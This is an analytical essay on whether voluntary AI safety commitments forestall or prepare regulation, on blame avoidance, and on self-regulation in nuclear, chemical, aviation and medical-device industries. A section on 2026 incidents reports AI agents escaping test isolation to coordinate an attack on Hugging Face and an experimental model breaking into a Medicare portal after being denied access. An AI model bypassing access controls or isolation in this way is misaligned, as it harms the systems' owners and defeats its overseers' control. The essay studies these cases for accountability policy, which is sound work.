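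In Maxwell and colleagues' model, voluntary effort is binding, as when a company has already built a cleaner production process into its plant. If the company could drop its precautions once campaigners stopped pressing for a law, the public might end up with neither the precautions nor the law. Safety frameworks don't bind AI companies in this way, so the reassuring part of the theory mostly doesn't apply to them.

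Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of the 17 chemicals covered by the 33/50 program in each US state from 1987 to 1992. They assumed the threat of regulation was greater where more people belonged to the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, two conservation groups. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents. For each extra member per thousand, releases per dollar of industrial output were lower by about 5% of the average. Releases per dollar fell in every state except Montana. They suggest that campaigning was still too hard there because a copper company had once dominated the state's politics.

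People who care about the environment may move to cleaner states, so Maxwell and colleagues used environmental group membership predicted from education, voting and other traits. But those traits could affect pollution in other ways, such as through stricter enforcement. A bigger limitation is that the data only show companies doing more where the threat of regulation seems greater, not that any law failed because they had done more.

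### Do promises change minds?

A promise can stop a law only if it changes the minds of people who would otherwise have demanded one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments on voters, government officials and activists, who were reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. The treatments concerned voluntary programs in which companies limit their own pollution. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019), the research covered support for regulation on six environmental issues.

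Relatively modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This is more surprising for activists and officials, since one might expect only inattentive voters to settle for a weak substitute. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Malhotra and colleagues see this as a limit on the strategy, because a single company can't easily use it alone.

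Such experiments measure what people think soon after learning about a program. In a real campaign, opponents would spend months telling them the program was weak. So the experiments make it plausible that voluntary programs forestall laws, but do not show how often they stop a bill. Delay may be the more common effect. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), which models companies, activists and regulators over time, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

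The White House accord comes closer to whole-industry participation than most AI promises, since six of the best-known American companies signed it. Yet more than half of voters in the November exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily in their vote. If the accord calmed the public, it didn't calm it much. Concern might have been higher without it, though, and some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills.

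### From a company policy to a legal duty

The published safety framework is the best example of a promise that turned into law.

| Date | Step | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Its reputation |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025 | Its reputation |
| March 2025 | Twelve companies have published one | Its reputation |
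| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sign the EU's code of practice, which covers frameworks | Having to show some other way that it complies with the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Fines, from January 2026 |
| By July 2026 | New York and Illinois have passed related laws | Penalties under state law |

One company's policy became a legal duty in two years. Before that process was complete, the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford described it in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit of February 2025. He argues that safety rules usually start as company policies, grow into joint promises with governments and then become standard practice, which legislators can require if too few companies follow it. He thinks the trial period is valuable because rules written in advance often go wrong, and he gives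 the example of the US law on environmental reviews, which has held up clean energy projects for years. By the time California voted on SB 53, a dozen companies had shown that publishing a framework was feasible.

SB 53 adopted only the easier half of the Seoul promise. Developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they have to halt a dangerous model only if their own framework requires it. This may suit the companies that wrote the first frameworks. Maxwell and colleagues mention related work showing that high-quality producers can act early to shape later rules, which is a motive for voluntary effort other than preventing a law.

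The events in California also partly fit the idea that voluntary commitments forestall laws. The legislature passed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, when METR counted three frameworks, and the lighter SB 53 when it counted twelve. The new frameworks may have made a lighter law look sufficient, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before most of them existed and gave other reasons. In 2025, OpenAI asked that signing the EU code or a federal testing agreement count as complying with state rules, which is better evidence that a company tried to substitute promises for laws.

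### State laws as a draft for a national one

OpenAI now presents state laws as a step toward a federal law. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard in practice, making it easier for Congress to adopt one formally. He credits California with the core disclosure rules, New York with showing that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent verification. He also wants federal legislation to be the basis for an international framework led by the United States.

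This argument treats promises as preparation for laws, and the order of events supports it so far. But Lehane wants states to stop at frameworks, incident reports and audits. If they all did, their similar laws could forestall stricter ones, just as promises can forestall laws, because Congress would have a ready-made standard that companies already followed. Whether that is bad depends on whether those three measures are enough, and the companies that would have to obey a stricter law are not neutral judges of that.

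### Promises in court

A promise may also gain legal force without a new statute. Wildeford, drawing on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, argues that this can happen through negligence suits. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for failing to take reasonable care. Courts often look at what similar companies do and what experts consider necessary to decide what was reasonable. If most developers test models for hacking ability before release, a developer that skipped the tests would find it harder to defend itself. The practice has to be common, but it doesn't have to be universal.

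Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have frameworks, so a court could already ask why a developer had none. It is less clear what the court could conclude from the frameworks, since wording like "may consider" is hard to use as a standard. If the leading companies weakened their frameworks together, a court that looks to common practice could also lower the standard. Some companies might promise less for fear that a plaintiff would quote their promises in court.

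A lawsuit also needs a victim who can trace the injury to a developer, and it can come only after the harm. Wildeford points out that ordinary industries learn from disasters. A 1911 dam collapse killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn. He also warns that companies drop promises when circumstances change, as Google did with its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. He supports voluntary commitments as a start but expects stronger measures to be necessary soon.

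### When voluntary commitments beat blanket rules

A third position is that voluntary commitments can do better than regulation that applies to everyone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) reach this conclusion in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* using an evolutionary game, a model in which players tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

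Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work toward a large prize. A developer that works safely pays a cost in each round and moves at normal speed. One that works unsafely pays nothing and moves faster, say 1.5 times as fast. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains. The best outcome depends on how likely the disaster is. At that speed:

- Below a risk of about 33%, the two developers earn most by both working unsafely, because they reach prizes sooner.
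- Between about 33% and 78%, they would earn most if both worked safely, but the unsafe strategy spreads anyway.
- Above about 78%, safe work spreads without any rule.

Only the middle range needs regulation, and the regulator may not know which range a new technology is in. If a sanction on all unsafe work takes few resources to impose and slows offenders a lot, it also suppresses risk-taking in the low range, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. If it takes many resources to impose, much of the unsafe work in the middle range continues.

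They then let developers choose whether to sign an agreement to work safely, with punishment only for those who sign and cheat. Signers work safely with other signers and unsafely against anyone who refuses, so a refuser can't exploit their caution. Safe work now spreads in the middle range, while developers in the low range don't sign. The result is similar whether a fellow signer or a public institution punishes cheats. Commitments therefore do better than blanket sanctions when nobody knows the risk beforehand and someone can reliably punish cheats. A regulator who knew the risk could aim sanctions at the right races and would need commitments less.

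Punishment for breaking a commitment matters a great deal in the model, but AI companies' actual promises include none. When the model's sanctions are inefficient, some developers sign and cheat. Han and colleagues say that soft law needs enforcement to work, so their result favours a scheme that companies may choose to join but that binds them once they do, over an accord like the one at the White House.

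The model also leaves out everyone except the developers, so in a disaster the unsafe winner loses its prize and no one else is harmed. If a disaster also did outsiders as much damage as the prize was worth, the risk below which unsafe work is best for everyone would fall from about 33% to about 17%. If the outside damage were nine times the prize, it would fall to about 3%. In the range where refusing to sign looks like healthy innovation, it could then be a way of shifting the harm of a disaster onto other people. Having more than two developers makes matters worse, because the range in which safe work spreads unaided disappears as the field grows. The model also has no legislature, so it can't show whether commitments delay a law.

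### What decides which way a promise goes

California turned part of the Seoul promise into law. The EU had already passed its AI Act and used the code of practice to fill in the details, while Britain still has only the promise. The text was the same in all three places, so the results probably differed because of the legislatures. Lawmakers who already have a bill or statute can use a promise as material for it, but where there is neither, the promise can easily become the whole policy.

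Lawmakers also need specific commitments to copy into law. They can require a company to publish a document by a certain date and check whether it did. The looser promises of 2023 give them almost nothing to enforce, though they may reassure voters just as well.

Outside checks are important because a promise nobody checks still reassures people when the company breaks it. METR and the Midas Project could name the companies that had missed the Seoul deadline, which showed legislators that promises alone didn't get every company to act. Public information had a similar effect on toxic chemical releases. Maxwell and colleagues cite research finding that, after a public register of releases appeared, the companies whose share prices fell most on the news later cut their releases more than others in their industries.

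The White House accord could still either delay a law or help prepare one. It commits the companies to outside auditors by 31 December, and the FRONTIER Act would also require audits. If the companies meet that date, they will find it harder to tell the new Congress that audits are impractical. But a company could also argue that a law is unnecessary because audits are already under way, even if no one outside the company ever sees the results.

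## Who takes the blame when safety fails?

When two parties share a task and it fails, each can point to something the other should have done. Blame avoidance means arranging responsibilities so that somebody else is blamed for a failure. It matters for AI safety because fear of blame is one of the main reasons officials and executives protect strangers.

In the earlier example of two $10 million safety measures, each measure saved the company $6 million and the government $7 million, part of it in votes. Suppose voters would blame a disaster mostly on the company, so the government saves only $4 million per measure. If the company and the government each pay for one measure, the government spends $10 million to save $8 million, so it refuses. A side payment from the company can't make both better off, because their combined savings would only equal the $20 million cost.

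### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person did to bring about the result, and whether that person could have known better and acted differently. He rejected putting all the blame on the person at the top, who may then answer for things he couldn't have known about while the people who did the harm escape. He also rejected sharing the blame equally, because then nobody in particular has to answer for anything.

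Politicians also have reasons to avoid taking on a task themselves. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. If a safety rule brings some voters gains worth 10 and others losses worth 6, and voters feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the rule's sponsor loses 12 in goodwill and gains 10. AI safety rules probably do worse, because voters can see a delayed product but not a disaster that a rule prevented. Weaver's list of tactics includes keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the buck.

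Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, sorted such tactics into three kinds in *The Blame Game* (2011):

- Presentation covers excuses, justifications, the timing of announcements and attempts to change the subject.
- Agency covers who is formally in charge, as when a minister hands a task to a contractor or a regulator.
- Policy covers the choice of rules and procedures that leave the decision-maker little to answer for, such as following a standard checklist or not acting at all.

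Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) use Hood's terms for the two roles in a blame game, "blame makers" and "blame takers". After an AI accident, governments and companies can each play both roles.

### Does delegating a decision shift the blame?

Bartling and Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012) with groups of four students in Zurich. Player A had to divide 20 points either fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could choose the split or pass the choice to B, who gained just as much as A from the unfair one. One of the other two players, drawn at random, could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group. In another version, A could leave the choice to a die.

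The table shows the average number of points that players lost as punishment after an unfair split.

| Who made the unfair choice | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B cut A's punishment by more than two-thirds. Total punishment stayed at about 5 points whether or not A delegated, so the blame moved to B. A players also delegated to avoid punishment. When the other players could punish, 56% of A players delegated, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating paid A better than either split, and when people played ten rounds, A players delegated more often in the later ones.

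Shifting blame did not make the results less fair, though, because most B players chose the fair split. With punishment possible, 61% of groups ended up with that split when A could delegate and 63% when A could not. A government that delegates safety to avoid blame could therefore still get good safety work if the company is conscientious.

Results from later experiments differ on how far blame moves. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that blame moved to the intermediary even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. *Shifting blame?* (Garofalo and Rott) found that recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves) found that people think better of a leader who accepts responsibility for a crisis than of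 one who deflects it. These results suggest that handing over a decision beforehand protects a leader better than making excuses afterwards.

### Convenience and motive

A government that relies on promises is in a position like A's. If a company's safeguards fail, officials can say the company broke its word. A company that has asked for rules can say it warned the legislature and nobody acted. The company's excuse is weaker, because the company made the decision that went wrong. Blaming a missing law or a race with rivals is closer to blaming the die, which reduced A's punishment but left A with most of it.

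An arrangement can protect someone from blame without having been chosen for that reason. Bartling and Fischbacher could show motive because delegation fell when they removed the threat of punishment. Outside a laboratory, the nearest substitute for this test is timing. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of how the US Congress dealt with asbestos, predicts when legislators will claim credit and when they will avoid blame, partly from what the public knows, and finds that the history fits. In AI, a government avoiding blame can be expected to hand tasks to companies when voters are likely to notice a failure, and to take them back when voters start to blame it for doing nothing. A government that delegates to get expertise can be expected to respond to changes in who has it.

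Officials' choices about what to know are another clue to whether they are avoiding blame. Trump's repeal of compulsory safety reports in January 2025 allowed the government to say it hadn't been told. But he repealed many other Biden orders at the same time, so his dislike of regulation explains the decision at least as well. He also presented the accord of September 2026 at his own ceremony, which looks more like claiming credit and will make the accord harder to disown if it fails.

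The earlier test of whether a company takes precautions before a law requires them still applies. Private records written before anyone was looking for someone to blame would be better evidence for either side, and one of the two main incidents of 2026 has produced some.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed the attack and was the first to tell the public, on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and it made this public the same week.

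OpenAI then investigated itself, while METR and another research group, Redwood, published their own reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No person told them to. Under Thompson's approach, blame depends on who designed the test, who checked the isolation, and whether they could have foreseen its failure. As outside reviewers, METR and Redwood can help answer these questions, but they have no power to punish anyone. Most of the costs OpenAI bore, including its pauses in training, were self-imposed.

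Two official inquiries in Washington have more power. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened one in September. Congressional investigators can seek documents and testimony and publicly embarrass a company, but they can't fine it.

The other inquiry is by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can treat a company's false public statements as deception, so it may be able to act against a developer that misdescribes its safeguards. Neither inquiry had announced a finding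 or a penalty by early October.

The FTC confirmed its inquiry one day after Trump signed the accord, so it was examining the companies under existing law while the White House was praising self-policing. That counts against the idea that Washington has left nobody answerable, though officials can also point to an open inquiry when asked what they are doing.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, denied it access to some information, it found a way in and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails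 and texts that the government released to Parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) provide some of the later dates.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and nobody at OpenAI or in the government notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old test runs |
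| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
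| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach after a call with Altman |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell anyone in Australia what had happened, including 30 days after it found out. The government then took nine days to pass the news from one of its agencies to the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI's 30-day delay was much more serious, because its staff knew what had happened, while the agency's staff first had to check a stranger's claim.

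OpenAI's timing also bears on whether its requests for regulation are sincere. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California, the day OpenAI published its appeal to Congress for binding rules. That same month, OpenAI called for a law requiring prompt notice of break-ins. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email. By then OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for about three weeks, though nothing public shows that Altman knew.

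The email understated the breach too. It described a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the keys and passwords that give access to other systems. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more after sending the email.

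OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff had seen the problem as technical and so had written to technical contacts. He also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, which was sensible advice, though OpenAI had just broken into one of those sites.

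*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Altman declined to attend and suggests that his presence would have drawn more coverage. Sending Kwon kept Altman out of the pictures. But Kwon didn't try to deflect the blame, and if Miller and Reeves's finding about political leaders holds for companies, his apology was also good strategy, so it is weak evidence of how sorry the company was.

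### What the Australian government answered for

Albanese had said in September that an inquiry would ask whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. The government itself had left the data on a dated system and had not noticed the breach for 84 days.

The Prime Minister's department ran the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia among the bodies that worked on it, so the agency that missed the breach helped examine the response. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld its findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. At the same press conference, Marles said the report showed that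 Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place".

Governments can have honest reasons for keeping a list of weaknesses from attackers. But ministers who withhold a report and summarise its flattering part are using what Hood calls presentation. In the released messages, staff showed a similar concern with presentation when they worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Most governments would worry about that, so the messages are weak evidence that anyone was hiding a failure.

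No penalty followed. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government was the victim and had called the breach unacceptable for weeks, so it could presumably have reported it. The problem of many hands explains the lack of a report well, because several bodies could have made one and none had to. Ministers may also have thought a prosecution would fail, since HeadTopics describes the agent as having broken no current law.

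The government does plan to take on more responsibility. It wants a safety regulator that can fine AI companies, and it may create a criminal offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm. The recommendations themselves create no duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). If ministers only wanted someone to blame, they already had OpenAI. Giving themselves the power to check models makes it easier for voters to blame them next time. But a regulator can also shield the politicians who create it from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher cite the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued that legislators hand a broad task to an agency partly to disguise their own responsibility for the results.

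### What exposure achieved without a penalty

Developers still bear some responsibility when it is vaguely defined. After the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI responded by searching its earlier test runs and found the Medicare breach. By the October hearing it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. Anthropic, which had had incidents of its own, reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the committee it had found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

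OpenAI also began reporting breaches faster. Kwon said the company had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with about 30 days for the Medicare breach. He credited new monitoring that flags improper internet use by models during training. No fine or new law had forced the change. This change and the pauses in training are good evidence that embarrassment can make a company do costly safety work.

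However, embarrassment works only when a failure becomes public, and the company often decides whether it does. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian Parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Hugging Face could detect and announce an attack on itself, but Services Australia did neither.

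Public exposure can encourage a company to hide a breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 5 units of reputation if it admits a breach and 15 if it hides the breach and gets caught. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, hiding the breach loses only 3 units on average, so a company that cares only about itself will hide it. The company will admit the breach if the chance of getting caught rises above a third, or if the loss from getting caught rises above 25. Public anger can increase that loss, but increasing the chance of getting caught requires victims or inspectors who can find a breach without the company's help.

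## What happened when other industries checked themselves?

Governments have left safety checks to industry before. American nuclear operators inspect one another, and American chemical companies used to grade themselves against a shared code. Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft, and European makers of medical devices hire private firms to approve their products. The nuclear scheme has the best record. The chemical code seems to have achieved little, and the aircraft and medical device arrangements failed to stop dangerous products from reaching the public.

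### Nuclear power

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By December, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and accredit their training. Each company kept the legal duty to run its reactors safely, and a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could still inspect a plant or shut it down.

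The plants pay for INPO, so its inspectors depend on the industry they judge. But they depend on all the operators together, and a plant that dislikes its inspectors can't hire gentler ones. Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more of INPO than of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Operators also have a financial reason to care about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a US law on nuclear accidents, they share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 operators would split a $10 billion bill equally, paying $200 million each. If the worst-run plant has a 1% chance of such an accident each year, it costs each of the other operators $2 million a year on average. Making it safe would be worth up to $98 million a year to the other 49 together.

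Embarrassment adds to the pressure. At INPO's annual conference, chief executives attend a closed session where the companies are ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on the industry after Three Mile Island, comes from the executives' sense that one company's accident could ruin them all.

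American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Utility officials give INPO much of the credit. But running time is an imperfect measure of safety, and companies that sell electricity would want their reactors running even without INPO. There were also no similar plants outside INPO to compare with its members, because its inspectors went to every plant in the country.

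Observers also disagree about why INPO worked. Claims Journal credits the involvement of top executives and a harsh but private peer review, and plays down federal authority. Rees thought the NRC mattered a great deal and called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

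*Who the Hell is Regulating Who*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, accuses the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. If that is right, the operators' fear of one another's accidents probably did more to make self-regulation work than Rees's gorilla metaphor suggests. Still, even a regulator that rarely acts can help private inspectors, since a company that ignores them knows they can take their findings to the regulator.

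### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a program called Responsible Care. Nash, who studied industry codes like this one, notes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

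Every member had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices but did not set targets for results. It required "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, without saying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to verify it. The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the code.

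The state could punish companies for breaking pollution laws but not for neglecting the code. But it required them to report their toxic releases, and King and Lenox used those reports to test the program. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

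Larger and better-known companies had more reputation to lose and, as one would expect, were more likely to be members. But members also tended to pollute more than similar non-members. After the program began, non-members' yearly cuts in releases sped up by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members. Measured plant by plant, the increases were about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members.

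This looks like free-riding, since a dirty company could join, benefit from the program's reputation and do little. King and Lenox describe the code as a possible "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. Other explanations fit too. Responsible Care may have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve, which would have helped the public without changing its members much. Members may also have reported their releases more fully at the start.

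In a stricter analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies, members still improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the study, so there were few changes in membership from which to estimate its effect. There is therefore no sign in the data that membership made companies cleaner, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

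The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security program with outside verification. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified similar collective-action problems in Australia's Responsible Care program.

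King and Lenox suggest why this scheme did worse than a fishing community that polices its own catch. A crew that overfishes depletes the stock it lives on, whereas a chemical company that pollutes a river damages mainly other people's water and suffers only if the public notices. Its trade association can therefore protect members by improving the industry's reputation rather than its conduct.

### Aircraft

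The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. Regulators elsewhere do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. In 2005 the FAA restructured the system and gave manufacturers more authority. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives acted for the FAA while the company paid their salaries.

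The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. False readings from that sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes four instances in which Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA failed to represent its interests. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, an automated flight-control function, activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds.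 Four of the authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is harsh, but it concedes that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules and that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had complied with them. This makes the case more worrying, because the arrangement could fail even when people followed it. Representatives often had no duty to pass on their concerns. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

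The FAA knew about the conflict of interest before the crashes. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegation program from arguing for the company. Boeing paid $12 million, after earning more than $80 billion in gross profits in the years when most of the violations occurred. According to the committee's staff, FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor. The agency could have refused to certify the MAX or grounded it after the first crash, but it did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second, when China, the EU and Canada had already acted.

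Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020, let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but tightened oversight. It set up a 24-person panel, including NASA employees and airline pilots, to examine manufacturers that certify their own large aircraft. The panel could enter a company's premises, read its unredacted records and interview its staff. The FAA could then limit, suspend or end the company's authority to certify. The act also authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff at the FAA. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* lists other provisions, which require the FAA to approve each delegated employee directly and allow civil penalties for supervisors who pressure them.

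Boeing still pays the representatives, so the law counters their conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Boeing's safety problems also continued. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production in response.

### Breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide and secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. EU law made PIP responsible for the safety of its products and required a certificate from a "notified body", a private certifier authorized by a member state. PIP chose and paid its own certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

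TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. In March 2010 French health inspectors visited the factory, found the unapproved silicone and took the implants off the market. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. PIP had gone bankrupt, so women who wanted compensation sued the certifier, which said that PIP had deceived it too.

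A German woman, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A certifier that never looked was therefore in a safer legal position than one that found something suspicious and ignored it. The court left the question of damages for patients to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

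French courts took longer and changed direction more than once. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court reopened the case in 2018, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent. More than a decade after the fraud came to light, a certifier could owe money to victims in one country and nothing in another for the same inspections.

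EU rules in force since May 2021 require certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, but each manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier.

### What separated the better schemes from the worse

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Boeing | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the safety duty | Each operator | Each company | Boeing, with the FAA certifying | PIP |
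| Who paid the checker | All operators jointly | Companies checked themselves | Boeing | PIP |
| What the state could do | Inspect plants and shut them down | Enforce pollution laws, but not the code | Refuse or ground the aircraft | Inspect the factory and ban the implants |
| Did one failure hurt other companies? | Yes, through shared costs and stricter rules | Yes, through reputation | Little | Little |
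| Penalty within the scheme | Low ranking, report to the NRC, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, never used | The FAA could withdraw Boeing's authority | Loss of the certificate |
| Result | Much better running record | Members improved no faster than others | 346 deaths | Unapproved silicone in thousands of patients |

A government's power to intervene was not enough by itself. The FAA and the French inspectors had all the power they needed, but they lacked information that people close to the product had or could have found. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, knew what was wrong at a plant and could tell the NRC. For oversight to work, then, bad news has to reach someone with the power to stop the activity.

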